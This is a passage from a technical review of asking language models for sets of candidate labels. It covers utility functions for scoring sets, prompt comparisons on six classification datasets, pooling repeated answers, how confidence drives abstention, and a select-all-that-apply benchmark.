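For larger sets, the utility function needs a value for every set size. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, write this value as g(|s|). A common choice is

g(|s|) = δ/|s| − γ/|s|²

With δ = 1.6 and γ = 0.6, a correct set of two labels scores 0.65 and a correct set of three scores 0.47. With δ = 2.2 and γ = 1.2, they score 0.80 and 0.60.

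Suppose the correct label for a news story about a trade dispute over computer chips is business with probability 40%, technology with 30%, world news with 25% and sport with 5%. The expected utility of an answer is the probability that it contains the correct label, multiplied by g for its size. Bold marks the highest value in each scoring column.

| Answer | Chance of containing the correct label | Discounted accuracy | Pair worth 0.65 | Pair worth 0.80 |
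|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40% | **0.400** | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Business, technology | 70% | 0.350 | **0.455** | 0.560 |
| Business, technology, world | 95% | 0.317 | 0.443 | **0.570** |
| All four | 100% | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

The best answer has one, two or three labels, depending on the scoring, although the probabilities are the same throughout.

Mortier and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds the best set. All sets of the same size have the same g, so the best set of each size contains the most probable labels. It is therefore enough to rank the labels by probability, compute the expected utility of the top one, top two, top three and so on, and choose the set with the highest value. With 77 labels, this means checking 77 sets instead of about 10²³.

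The search can often stop earlier. Mortier and colleagues show that, for most utility functions in common use, the expected utility never rises again once it has started to fall. This holds when each added label increases 1/g by at least as much as the previous one did. In the last column of the table, the search would stop at the fall from 0.570 to 0.475 even if there were more labels to try.

*Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best set always includes the most probable label, so its hit rate is at least as high as the accuracy of the top label alone. This isn't guaranteed when the model is prompted separately for a set, because it may leave out the label it would have given when asked for only one.

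The narrowing score is also a special case of a function in Mortier and colleagues' framework if it is applied to each answer separately and a wrong answer gets zero. With 77 labels, a pair containing the correct label scores 0.987, so a second label is worth adding if it is more than 1/75 as likely as the first. With four labels, it has to be more than half as likely.

### Rules for other goals

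A researcher may prefer to limit the set size or the miss rate instead of assigning a utility to each answer. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) surveys the main options and derives the best rule for each, assuming the true probabilities are known.

| Goal | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Fewest misses, with at most k labels per item | Take the k most probable labels |
| Fewest misses, with a limit on average set size | Take every label above a fixed probability |
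| Smallest sets, with a limit on the chance of a miss for each item | Add labels in order of probability until their total reaches the target |
| Smallest sets, with a limit on the average miss rate | Take every label above a fixed probability |
| Lowest total of miss rate plus λ times average set size | Take every label with a probability of at least λ |

Several of these rules resemble requests and methods that researchers already use. Researchers use K-guesses prompts to ask for the k most probable labels, and Li and Roth's classifier added labels until their total probability reached 95%. Including a label with probability p lowers the chance of a miss by p but adds λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least λ. Asking for every label with at least a 10% chance of being correct therefore corresponds to setting λ at 0.1.

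Chzhen and colleagues stress that no rule is best for every purpose, but a fixed number of labels can be wasteful when items differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of 500 doubtful questions and 500 easy ones, giving every question two labels would leave about 75 misses. A 10% cut-off would add a second label only to the doubtful questions and leave about 80 misses, so the fixed rule uses 500 more labels to prevent about five misses.

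### Choosing the value of a correct pair

The choice between 0.65 and 0.80 can change which prompt scores higher, but neither number is based on a particular user's needs. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes finding the value by asking the user to compare results. It uses a family of utility functions with one parameter, θ, in which a correct pair is worth (θ + 1)/4. At θ = 1 the pair is worth 0.50, so sets are never better than the best single label. At θ = 3 it is worth 1, the same as a correct single label. Above 3, a pair would be better even when the model was certain of one label.

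In one example, a classifier gives the correct single label on 80% of items. A more cautious version gives a correct single label on 65% and a correct pair on 20%. The two have equal utility if a correct pair is worth 0.75, because 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the cautious version values a correct pair at more than 0.75, and a user who prefers the other values it at less. Each choice halves the range of possible values, and the next comparison tests the midpoint of the remaining range. On standard tabular and image datasets, the procedure converged on the target value after showing a small number of items.

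Lopes de Souza and colleagues also note that set size may not capture everything users care about. If the correct label is "car", a set of three vehicles may be more useful than a set containing "car" and an animal, even though it is larger. Users may also prefer a wrong pair to a wrong single label, because the pair at least signals that the answer is unreliable. The utility functions above give both wrong answers a score of zero.

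### Scoring a set without probabilities

The rule for finding the best set needs a probability for every label, but a reply such as "description, entity" contains none. The pair is the better answer at both standard values if the model's probabilities for the two labels are 45% and 40%, but they might instead be 90% and 5%, which would make "description" alone better. The reply looks the same either way, so nobody can check it directly against the rule. Asking for probabilities as well may not help, because models often state them inaccurately.

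*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) argues that sets and single answers are comparable because a user can always take the candidate with the highest confidence score from a set. This comparison is of limited use for sets from the all-possible and add-if-unsure prompts, which come without such scores.

Researchers can still measure the average utility of prompted sets on items with known labels, but they need the number of correct answers at each set size, because the overall hit rate and average set size don't determine average utility. Suppose two labellers each give 50 single labels and 50 pairs, and each has a hit rate of 90%. One is right on all 50 single labels and 40 pairs, and the other on 40 single labels and all 50 pairs. If a correct single label is worth 1, a correct pair 0.65 and a wrong answer 0, their average utilities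 are 0.76 and 0.725.

A researcher can also test whether the pairs were worthwhile as a group by running both prompts on the same items and comparing the answers on those where the set prompt produced a pair. Suppose the single labels were right on 60% of these items, for an average utility of 0.60, and the pairs contained the correct label on 85%. The pairs' average utility is then 0.68 if u is 0.80, which is higher than that of the single labels, but 0.55 if u is 0.65, which is lower.

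Zaffalon and colleagues' experiments show that such a comparison can be close. On simulated tasks with two labels, they compared an ordinary classifier with a cautious one that sometimes returned both. After training on 25 examples, the cautious classifier returned both labels for 20% of items, and the ordinary classifier was right on 64% of those. Returning both labels is always correct on these tasks, so it scored 0.65 each time, slightly above the ordinary classifier's average of 0.64. At 0.60, the bottom of their suggested range, it would have scored below that average. With 100 training examples, the cautious classifier returned both labels for only 4% of items. The ordinary classifier was right on 54% of those, so returning both would have scored higher at either value.

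Researchers can test whether the labels in a set are well chosen by comparing it with another set of the same size. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) does this for question answering. Its sets contained the correct meaning on 86–91% of questions when the model had the source passage and on 76–88% when it did not. Equally long lists of a standard model's top sampled answers contained it on 66–86%. Because the sets and lists were the same length, the difference cannot come from naming more candidates. A similar test for labelling would compare each set from an all-possible prompt with the same number of labels from a K-guesses prompt.

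## What asking for a set does to the error rate

Xia and colleagues compared the single-label, add-if-unsure and all-possible prompts on about 56,000 texts from six public datasets, using GPT-3.5 as the labeller. Both set prompts lowered the miss rate on every dataset. The all-possible prompt removed between 40% and 84% of the misses, and its answers averaged two labels or fewer.

The table gives the hit rate for each prompt, with the average set size in brackets.

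| Dataset | What the labels describe | Number of labels | Single label | Add-if-unsure | All-possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 71.07% | 74.65% (1.07) | 89.09% (1.70) |
| Medical Abstracts | Medical condition | 5 | 62.28% | 79.06% (1.56) | 88.99% (1.95) |
| Banking | Customer's request | 77 | 66.08% | 76.99% (1.74) | 80.14% (2.00) |
| AGNews | News topic | 4 | 88.73% | 94.47% (1.30) | 97.19% (1.70) |
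| RCT | Role of a sentence in a report of a medical trial | 5 | 65.18% | 75.18% (1.56) | 79.15% (1.81) |
| DBpedia | Kind of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 14 | 95.41% | 98.59% (1.37) | 99.25% (1.75) |

With the add-if-unsure prompt, GPT-3.5 added about ten times as many labels per item on Banking as on TREC, although its single labels were wrong about equally often on the two datasets. Switching to the all-possible prompt therefore raised the hit rate on TREC by another 14 points. On DBpedia, the switch added 38 labels but less than one hit for every hundred entries.

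The all-possible prompt did worst on Banking relative to the number of labels it produced. GPT-3.5 gave two labels per message and still missed the customer's actual request 20% of the time. On Medical Abstracts, its sets were about the same size but missed the correct label only 11% of the time, even though its single-label answers were slightly less accurate there than on Banking.

### Where the extra labels did not pay

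The F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of labels an answer rules out, rose less consistently. Bold marks the best prompt for each dataset.

| Dataset | Single label | Add-if-unsure | All-possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 83.1 | 85.0 | **87.5** |
| Medical Abstracts | 76.8 | **82.4** | 82.1 |
| Banking | 79.6 | 86.6 | **88.5** |
| AGNews | **94.0** | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| RCT | 78.9 | **80.3** | 79.5 |
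| DBpedia | 97.7 | **97.9** | 96.7 |

Both set prompts scored below single labels on AGNews, and the all-possible prompt also scored below them on DBpedia. Xia and colleagues name only AGNews as an exception in their summary. GPT-3.5's single labels were already right on 89% of the news stories and 95% of the encyclopedia entries, so there were few errors for a second label to correct. AGNews also has only four topics, so each extra label carries a large penalty under this score.

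F1 barely penalizes a second label on Banking, but a score that gives a correct pair a fixed value can favor single labels. All-possible answers on Banking averaged 2.00 labels. If every one had been a pair, their average utility would be 0.52 with a correct pair worth 0.65, and 0.64 with a correct pair worth 0.80. Both are below the 0.66 that single labels score.

On TREC, whether the all-possible prompt scores higher than the single-label prompt depends on how much a correct pair is worth. Suppose 70% of the all-possible answers were pairs and the rest single labels. Their average utility would be 0.65 to 0.68 if a correct pair is worth 0.65, and 0.75 to 0.77 if it is worth 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the single-label prompt. Where it falls in each range depends on whether the misses were pairs or single labels. These ranges are illustrative, because Xia and colleagues report only average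 set sizes. If GPT-3.5 gave many single labels and a few long lists, the true utilities could be higher.

### Comparing the gains with random padding

To estimate how much of the gain random labels would have brought, suppose a program starts with the single-label answers and adds the same number of extra labels, spread at random over the items and over the labels not yet in each answer. With C possible labels, the expected rise in the hit rate is

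single-label miss rate × extra labels per item / (C − 1)

On TREC, the single-label miss rate is 28.93% and the all-possible prompt adds 0.70 labels per question. Adding that many labels at random would raise the hit rate by about 4 percentage points (28.93 × 0.70 / 5), but it actually rose by 18. The table gives the same comparison for every dataset, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Add-if-unsure: actual gain | Add-if-unsure: random padding | All-possible: actual gain | All-possible: random padding |
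|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 3.6 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| Medical Abstracts | 16.8 | 5.3 | 26.7 | 9.0 |
| Banking | 10.9 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.4 |
| AGNews | 5.7 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| RCT | 10.0 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| DBpedia | 3.2 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Both prompts beat random padding on all six datasets. The margin is narrowest on RCT, where padding alone would have produced about half the gain. The huge ratio on Banking is weak evidence of the model's skill, since a random guess among the 76 remaining labels is almost never right.

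*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) used a similar check. It built sets of answer options from the probabilities of two models, Qwen and Jais, and adjusted the size of the sets until they contained the correct option about 90% of the time. A random subset would need 90% of the options to do that. Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, while Jais's contained 86% and 89%, only slightly fewer than a random subset would need. On TREC, a random set would need about 5.3 of the six types to match the all-possible prompt's hit rate, while GPT-3.5 needed 1.7.

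Random padding is still a weak baseline. A stronger one would always add the label that people or models most often confuse with the first. On RCT, for example, a program could add "objective" to every answer of "background", because the opening sentences of a medical abstract often blur the two. Such a rule needs some items with known labels, but it doesn't require judging each text. If it performed as well as the set prompts, their extra labels would reflect general knowledge of which categories overlap rather than doubt about particular items.

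### Better labels or better targeting

GPT-3.5 could have beaten random padding by choosing more likely labels to add, or by adding them to the items where its first label was wrong. Two extreme cases on TREC show how much each could contribute. Per hundred questions, GPT-3.5 gets 29 wrong with the single-label prompt and adds 70 labels with the all-possible prompt.

- **Perfect labels, no targeting.** The model adds one label to each of 70 questions picked at random. About 20 of these had a wrong first label, and the added label is correct every time. The hit rate rises by 20 points.
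- **Perfect targeting, random labels.** The model adds all 70 labels to the 29 questions it got wrong, but picks them at random from the other five types. One in five is correct, so the hit rate rises by 14 points.

The 18-point rise is more than perfect targeting alone could produce, so the added labels must have been better than random. The averages are consistent with very well-chosen labels and no targeting, or with moderately good labels and moderately good targeting. On RCT, either perfect targeting with random labels or good labels with no targeting could explain the whole gain.

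The add-if-unsure results hint that the model adds second labels more often where its first label is wrong. On TREC, GPT-3.5 added only seven labels per hundred questions. If it had picked those questions at random, about two of them would have had a wrong first label, so even perfect second labels would have raised the hit rate by only 2.0 points, but it rose by 3.6. On AGNews, the hit rate rose by 5.7 points, compared with at most 3.4 expected from random picks. On DBpedia, it rose by 3.2, compared with 1.7.

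This reasoning assumes that the first label stayed the same under both prompts, but the new wording may have changed it. To settle the question, a researcher would need to compare both answers for each item and see whether the sets were larger where the single label was wrong.

### Pooling repeated answers

A researcher can also get a set without asking for one. The simplest way is to send the single-label prompt several times at a temperature above zero and collect every label that appears. If the model answers "entity" six times and "description" four times, the set is "entity, description". The researcher can also vary the prompt's format or the order of its worked examples each time, instead of repeating it unchanged.

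Xia and colleagues tried all of these on TREC. The last column of the table shows the rise in the hit rate over the single-label prompt, divided by the number of extra labels. A value of 38 means that for every hundred extra labels, 38 more answers included the correct label.

| Method | Calls per question | Hit rate | Set size | New hits per 100 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-if-unsure prompt | 1 | 74.65% | 1.07 | 51 |
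| All-possible prompt | 1 | 89.09% | 1.70 | 26 |
| 5 repeated answers | 5 | 77.59% | 1.17 | 38 |
| 10 repeated answers | 10 | 79.92% | 1.25 | 35 |
| 20 repeated answers | 20 | 82.36% | 1.32 | 35 |
| 40 repeated answers | 40 | 84.30% | 1.39 | 34 |
| 5 orders of examples | 5 | 79.15% | 1.21 | 38 |
| 5 prompt formats | 5 | 83.82% | 1.30 | 43 |

The all-possible prompt had the highest hit rate, but its extra labels added fewer hits per label than those from pooling. For a thousand questions, it takes 1,000 calls and finds the correct type for 891. Pooling forty answers per question takes 40,000 calls and finds the correct type for 843, though it leaves 310 fewer labels for someone to sort through.

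Comparing the gain per extra label is slightly unfair to the all-possible prompt, because the first extra labels fix the easiest errors. Per hundred questions, its sets contain 31 more labels and 4.8 more hits than the sets pooled from forty answers, or about 15 hits per hundred extra labels. Adding 31 random labels to the pooled sets would add only about one hit.

The results also don't show that prompting would beat pooling repeated answers at the same average set size. Each doubling of the number of repeated answers added about two points to the hit rate and 0.07 or 0.08 labels to the average set. If that trend continued, 640 answers per question would give sets of about 1.67 labels with a hit rate of about 92%, higher than the all-possible prompt's 89%. The actual hit rate might be lower, because the last doubling brought a smaller gain and the model may give the same wrong label every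 time for some questions. Making 640 calls per question would also be too expensive for most people.

Pooling answers from five prompt formats gave a higher hit rate than pooling twenty answers to the same prompt, with slightly smaller sets and a quarter of the calls. This fits Liu's finding that equivalent wordings often lead to different TREC labels. Varying the format looks like the best pooling method in the table for someone who wants narrow sets and can make five calls.

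Pooling also gives a count for each label, which a single list does not. A label that appears in 18 of 20 answers probably deserves more weight than one that appears once, and a researcher can shorten the set by dropping the rare labels. Xia and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking for a set forty times and keeping the labels that appeared most often. They report that this raised the hit rate on TREC further.

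### Why a list can differ from a pool

Xia and colleagues argue that a set prompt draws on the model's own uncertainty, while pooling relies on randomness. But pooling can also reflect the model's uncertainty, since a model that gives two labels similar probabilities should produce both over repeated calls. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) makes this argument for pooling. It also points out the main advantage of a list, which is that the model has its earlier labels in context and is therefore more likely to write a different one next. In separate calls, the model has no record of its earlier answers and may repeat the same label. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) draws the same distinction, calling the list method enumeration and the separate calls parallel sampling.

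A low temperature makes repetition more likely. Xia and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for repeated answers in their main experiments, which squares the ratio between two words' probabilities. A label that is a third as likely as the leading one therefore appears only a ninth as often. A higher temperature would produce wider pools of labels but also let in more unlikely ones.

Models may also be poor at reproducing a spread of answers over separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked GPT-4o for random outcomes with known probabilities, either one per call or as a list. It measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between target probabilities and observed frequencies, so zero means a perfect match.

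| Task | One outcome per call | Lists of 2 | Lists of 5 | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Number from 1 to 5, all equally likely | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Two outcomes, unequal chances | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Five outcomes, unequal chances | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A distance of 0.45 for the coin means one side came up in about 95% of the separate calls, even at a temperature of 1. When GPT-4o wrote two tosses in one reply, the two sides came up equally often overall. If something similar happens in labelling, a model could judge two labels equally plausible but give the same one in almost every call, and a pool of those answers would miss the other. The comparison with labelling is imperfect because GPT-4o was deliberately simulating chance and could balance its list by counting.

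Repeated answers can also agree on a mistake. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) had four models label texts ten times. The most common label was correct 81% of the time when more than 90% of the repetitions agreed with it, and 68% of the time when no more than half did. Pooling the repetitions would therefore have added labels to texts that the models were only somewhat more likely to mislabel, and would have left about a fifth of the most consistent labels wrong with few or no alternatives. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was higher for the larger models, at 0.36 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek V3.1, than for the small Llama 3.2, where it was about zero.

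The more recent *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compares lists and pools directly, though on open questions instead of labelling. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give one answer using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. They rewarded one version for correct answers and another for correct answers with accurate confidence. They then either sampled three separate answers or asked the same model for a list of three. The questions were medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, and factual questions from which they had removed some of the necessary background text.

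| Questions and training reward | Correct answers per question: samples / list | Words and word pieces written: samples / list | Accuracy of one chosen answer: samples / list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, correctness | 0.62 / 0.67 | 1,191 / 695 | 50% / 42% |
| Diagnosis, correctness and confidence | 0.65 / 0.49 | 1,378 / 703 | 55% / 32% |
| Missing background, correctness | 0.17 / 0.23 | 1,466 / 551 | 19% / 17% |
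| Missing background, correctness and confidence | 0.22 / 0.23 | 1,782 / 670 | 17% / 17% |

The chosen answer was either the first on the list or one of the three samples picked at random. Lists took 42% to 62% less text and produced more correct answers in three of the four comparisons, but did clearly worse in the fourth. On the diagnosis questions, the first answer on the list was also less accurate than a single sample.

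Nearly all the answers in the lists were distinct, whereas the separate samples often repeated one another, so part of the gain may come from naming more candidates. When Puri and colleagues trained the model to write lists, rewarding it for each correct answer, the number of correct answers per question rose to 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.27 on the questions with missing background. This suggests that when a model's training has rewarded only single answers, prompting it for a list does not bring out all the correct answers it could give.

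### Results from other models

Xia and colleagues repeated the TREC comparison with GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the gain that adding the same number of labels at random would have produced.

| Model | Single-label hit rate | All-possible hit rate | Set size | Actual gain (points) | Random padding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.80% | 89.56% | 2.06 | 20.8 | 6.6 |
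| GPT-3.5 | 71.07% | 89.09% | 1.70 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.53% | 96.28% | 1.44 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

The all-possible prompt removed between 62% and 70% of each model's misses. GPT-4o gained the fewest points because it had the fewest misses to correct. It also named fewer labels than the other two models, but it still added 44 labels per hundred questions to correct about nine misses. That is 20 corrected misses per hundred extra labels, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5.

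GPT-4o's F1 was almost the same with the all-possible prompt (93.6) as with single labels (93.4). The two would also be close in average utility if a correct pair were worth 0.80. The all-possible prompt would average between 0.87 and 0.88 if every set had one or two labels, and single labels score 0.875. If a correct pair were worth 0.65, single labels would be clearly better.

The models differed more in their response to the add-if-unsure prompt. It raised Llama 3.1's hit rate by 16.5 points, from 68.80% to 85.34%, but raised GPT-3.5's by only 3.6 points.

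All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to current models. A model whose single labels are right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from a set. Some of its remaining misses may be items where the reference label is wrong or a second label is equally defensible. But a stronger model might be better at identifying which items need a second label, and so add fewer unnecessary ones. Xia and colleagues' averages for GPT-4o give some support for this, but they cover only one dataset.

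Sets could be especially useful in occupation coding, where survey staff assign each job description to one of many similar categories. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that shortens the list to five codes and has Qwen3-14B choose one. If the model returns several codes, the program treats the reply as an error and prompts it again until it returns a single code. The system repeats this process five times, with a different shortlist each time, and takes the majority vote. The five choices for each job description could be combined into a pooled set, and the model sometimes returns a prompted set as well, but the system keeps only one code. Saving the discarded codes would let researchers measure how often they include the correct one, with little extra work.

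*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) combines lists with repetition in medical diagnosis. A model is given one of 302 published hospital cases and lists up to seven diagnoses, then repeats the task. The scoring tracks what share of the reference diagnoses the model has found after each attempt, and what share of its suggestions are on the reference list. Doctors expect several diagnoses for each case, so the task has no single correct label. The same procedure would work for labelling, where it could show whether a second request for a set finds labels that the first one missed.

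## Whether models name more labels when they are unsure

Extra labels help most on items that a single label would get wrong. Xia and colleagues' averages suggest but don't directly show that GPT-3.5 added more labels to those items.

To name more labels on the items it gets wrong, a model needs an internal signal of doubt that is stronger on those items, and that signal has to affect how many labels it writes. Because a language model writes labels one after another, the signal must still influence it after the first label, when it either stops or continues. Most evidence on how doubt affects behaviour comes from experiments on abstention, and most evidence on writing several labels comes from multi-label tasks, but both differ from set answers in important ways.

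### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first round, the model had to answer every question. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The second round repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. Because the confidence came from the first round, the chance to abstain could not have influenced it.

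GPT-4o abstained more often in the second round when it had been less confident in the first. A 10-point drop in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether it was just avoiding certain kinds of question, and found that confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's general difficulty, its topic and wording, or how closely it matched text on Wikipedia.

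That shows a link between doubt and behaviour, but not that the model abstained on the right questions. The totals from the two rounds allow a rough check of whether it did.

| | Right in the first round | Wrong in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the second round | 300 | 134 |
| Abstained in the second round | 337 | 229 |
| Total | 637 | 363 |

GPT-4o abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. These two percentages are estimates that assume the model kept its first-round choice whenever it answered, and its preferred option stayed the same on 82% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

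GPT-4o's abstentions depended only loosely on its confidence, which was a much better guide to which answers were wrong. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, so a program that withheld the 566 least confident answers would probably have caught most of the mistakes. For the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, this was true only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%, so withholding its least confident answers would still have left many mistakes.

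Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, but they helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities. The ratings and probabilities were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). In Gemma, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity just before the answer could partly reconstruct both. The classifier was no better than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it found no additional information about the model's mistakes.

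### Changing the confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have some other cause, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. To find the pattern, they averaged these numbers over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where the preference was weak. Adding the pattern should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should make the model act less confident.

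Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of 500 other questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

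The steering evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears from these numbers, because the 50 questions were chosen based on the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly encode a preference for or against the abstain option.

Steering also didn't make Gemma withhold mainly wrong answers. At one extreme, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. At the other, it answered 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. It withheld about 59 more answers per hundred questions at the second extreme than at the first, and roughly half of those were right. If doubt controls the number of labels in a set answer in the same way, a less confident Gemma would name more labels on nearly every question.

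### Telling the model where to draw the line

In the last phase, the prompt instructed the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they did not follow the thresholds exactly. GPT-4o, for example, abstained half the time at a threshold of 46% even when its confidence was 80%. DeepSeek's model weighted its confidence and the threshold about equally, while Gemma weighted its confidence much less than the threshold.

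Gemma also needed a different prompt, because with the original wording it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A labelling prompt that asks for every label with at least a 10% chance of being correct may have the same problem. It will probably change the size of the sets, but the model's actual cut-off could be far from 10%, and finding it would require a test on items with known labels.

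Several things limit how far these results carry over to set answers:

- Abstaining is a single yes-or-no decision. To widen an answer, the model also has to compare the remaining labels and work out which to add. The inconsistent confidences that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected for rival options suggest that models may do this poorly.
- The second-round prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Some abstentions may reflect that warning.
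- The models replied with a single number and did not reason first.
- The willingness to abstain varied enormously, from 27% to 82% of questions across the four models analysed. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% and was left out.

### Writing labels one at a time

A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. When it writes "description, entity", it first picks "description", then picks "entity" with "description" already written. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, recorded the probabilities of all the labels each time the model picked one. They had versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters label short texts for emotions or moral values, where several labels can be true at once.

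The label about to be written often had a probability near 100% and the rest had almost none, especially in the larger and fine-tuned models. Once that label was written, the next label's probability rose to a similar level, even though it had often been close to zero one step earlier.

The runner-up at the first step did not reliably predict the next label. On the SemEval dataset of tweets, which has 11 emotions, when models wrote a second label, it was not the runner-up between 48% and 69% of the time. On GoEmotions, a set of online comments whose 27 emotions had been merged into seven, the range was 22% to 50%. When the runner-up was not the second label, it usually did not appear later either.

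These results suggest that reading the whole set from the first step's probabilities as a shortcut, for example by keeping every label above 10%, would often produce a different set from the one the model would write. They also mean that a high probability for one label at the first step is not necessarily overconfidence, because it is the probability of writing that label first. A model that rates description and entity as equally plausible for "What is bipolar disorder?", but always starts with the one that comes first in the prompt, would give that label nearly 100%.

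Ma and colleagues also checked whether the label probabilities showed that the model was about to stop. If doubt controlled the length of the list, the remaining labels should have had higher probabilities when the model was going to continue. In most cases there was little difference, and for some models the second-ranked label had a higher probability when the list was about to end. The comparison covers only the labels, so the probability of ending the list, which directly determines its length, could still be related to the model's doubt.

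To test whether the later labels were already planned, they trained a simple classifier to predict the model's labels from its internal activity while it wrote the first one. The table gives the classifier's standard F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of right labels that it finds) into one number, with 1 being perfect.

| Dataset | 8B model: all labels | 8B model: labels after the first | 70B model: all labels | 70B model: labels after the first |
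|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Moral values | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| SemEval | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that models predict labels one at a time instead of jointly. The results on the first two datasets fit this conclusion well, but on SemEval, where texts often have several emotions, the later labels were nearly as predictable as the full list. The classifier used only the network's last layer, so it could also have missed information about later labels elsewhere in the network.

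The number of labels depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. The share of outputs with several labels roughly matched the share of the ten examples that had several. Xia and colleagues' prompt, which told GPT-3.5 to add labels if it was unsure, produced an average of 1.07 labels on TREC. That average may therefore reflect their single-label examples as much as GPT-3.5's uncertainty.

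These results all come from one family of models, which wrote their labels without reasoning first. A model that compares the candidates in a written chain of reasoning could produce the whole set there before it starts its answer. The label probabilities in the answer might then be just as peaked, because the model would be copying the labels from its reasoning.

### Choosing too few of the correct options

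*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models can write a list of the right length. It contains 1,604 "select all that apply" questions about reading passages, news stories, toxic comments, biomedical papers, laws and business events in biotechnology. Each question has from 3 to about 15 options. At least two are correct, and the average number of correct options is about 3.6. The main score is exact match, the share of questions on which the model selects every correct option and nothing else.

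The best of the 27 models, OpenAI's o3, reached 41.8%. The table shows some of the models, along with crowd workers with no special expertise. The count error is the average number of options chosen minus the number that are correct.

| | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Count error | Right number chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 46% |
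| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% | −0.43 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22% |
| Crowd workers | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34% |

Most of the options the models selected were correct, but they left out other correct ones. Twenty of the models wrote out their selections, and 18 of those chose too few on average, with a mean shortfall of about 0.4 options across the 20. The shortfall grew with the number of correct options. For the other seven, all small models, Xu and colleagues counted an option as selected if its first-step probability was above a cut-off. These models fell short by 0.9 to 2.4 options, but given what Ma and colleagues found about first-step probabilities, that shortfall probably reflects the method more than what the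 models would have written.

A model can also choose the right number of options on average but often choose too many or too few on individual questions. GPT-4.1's average was almost exactly right, yet it chose the right number on fewer than half of the questions. Its excesses and shortfalls roughly cancelled out.

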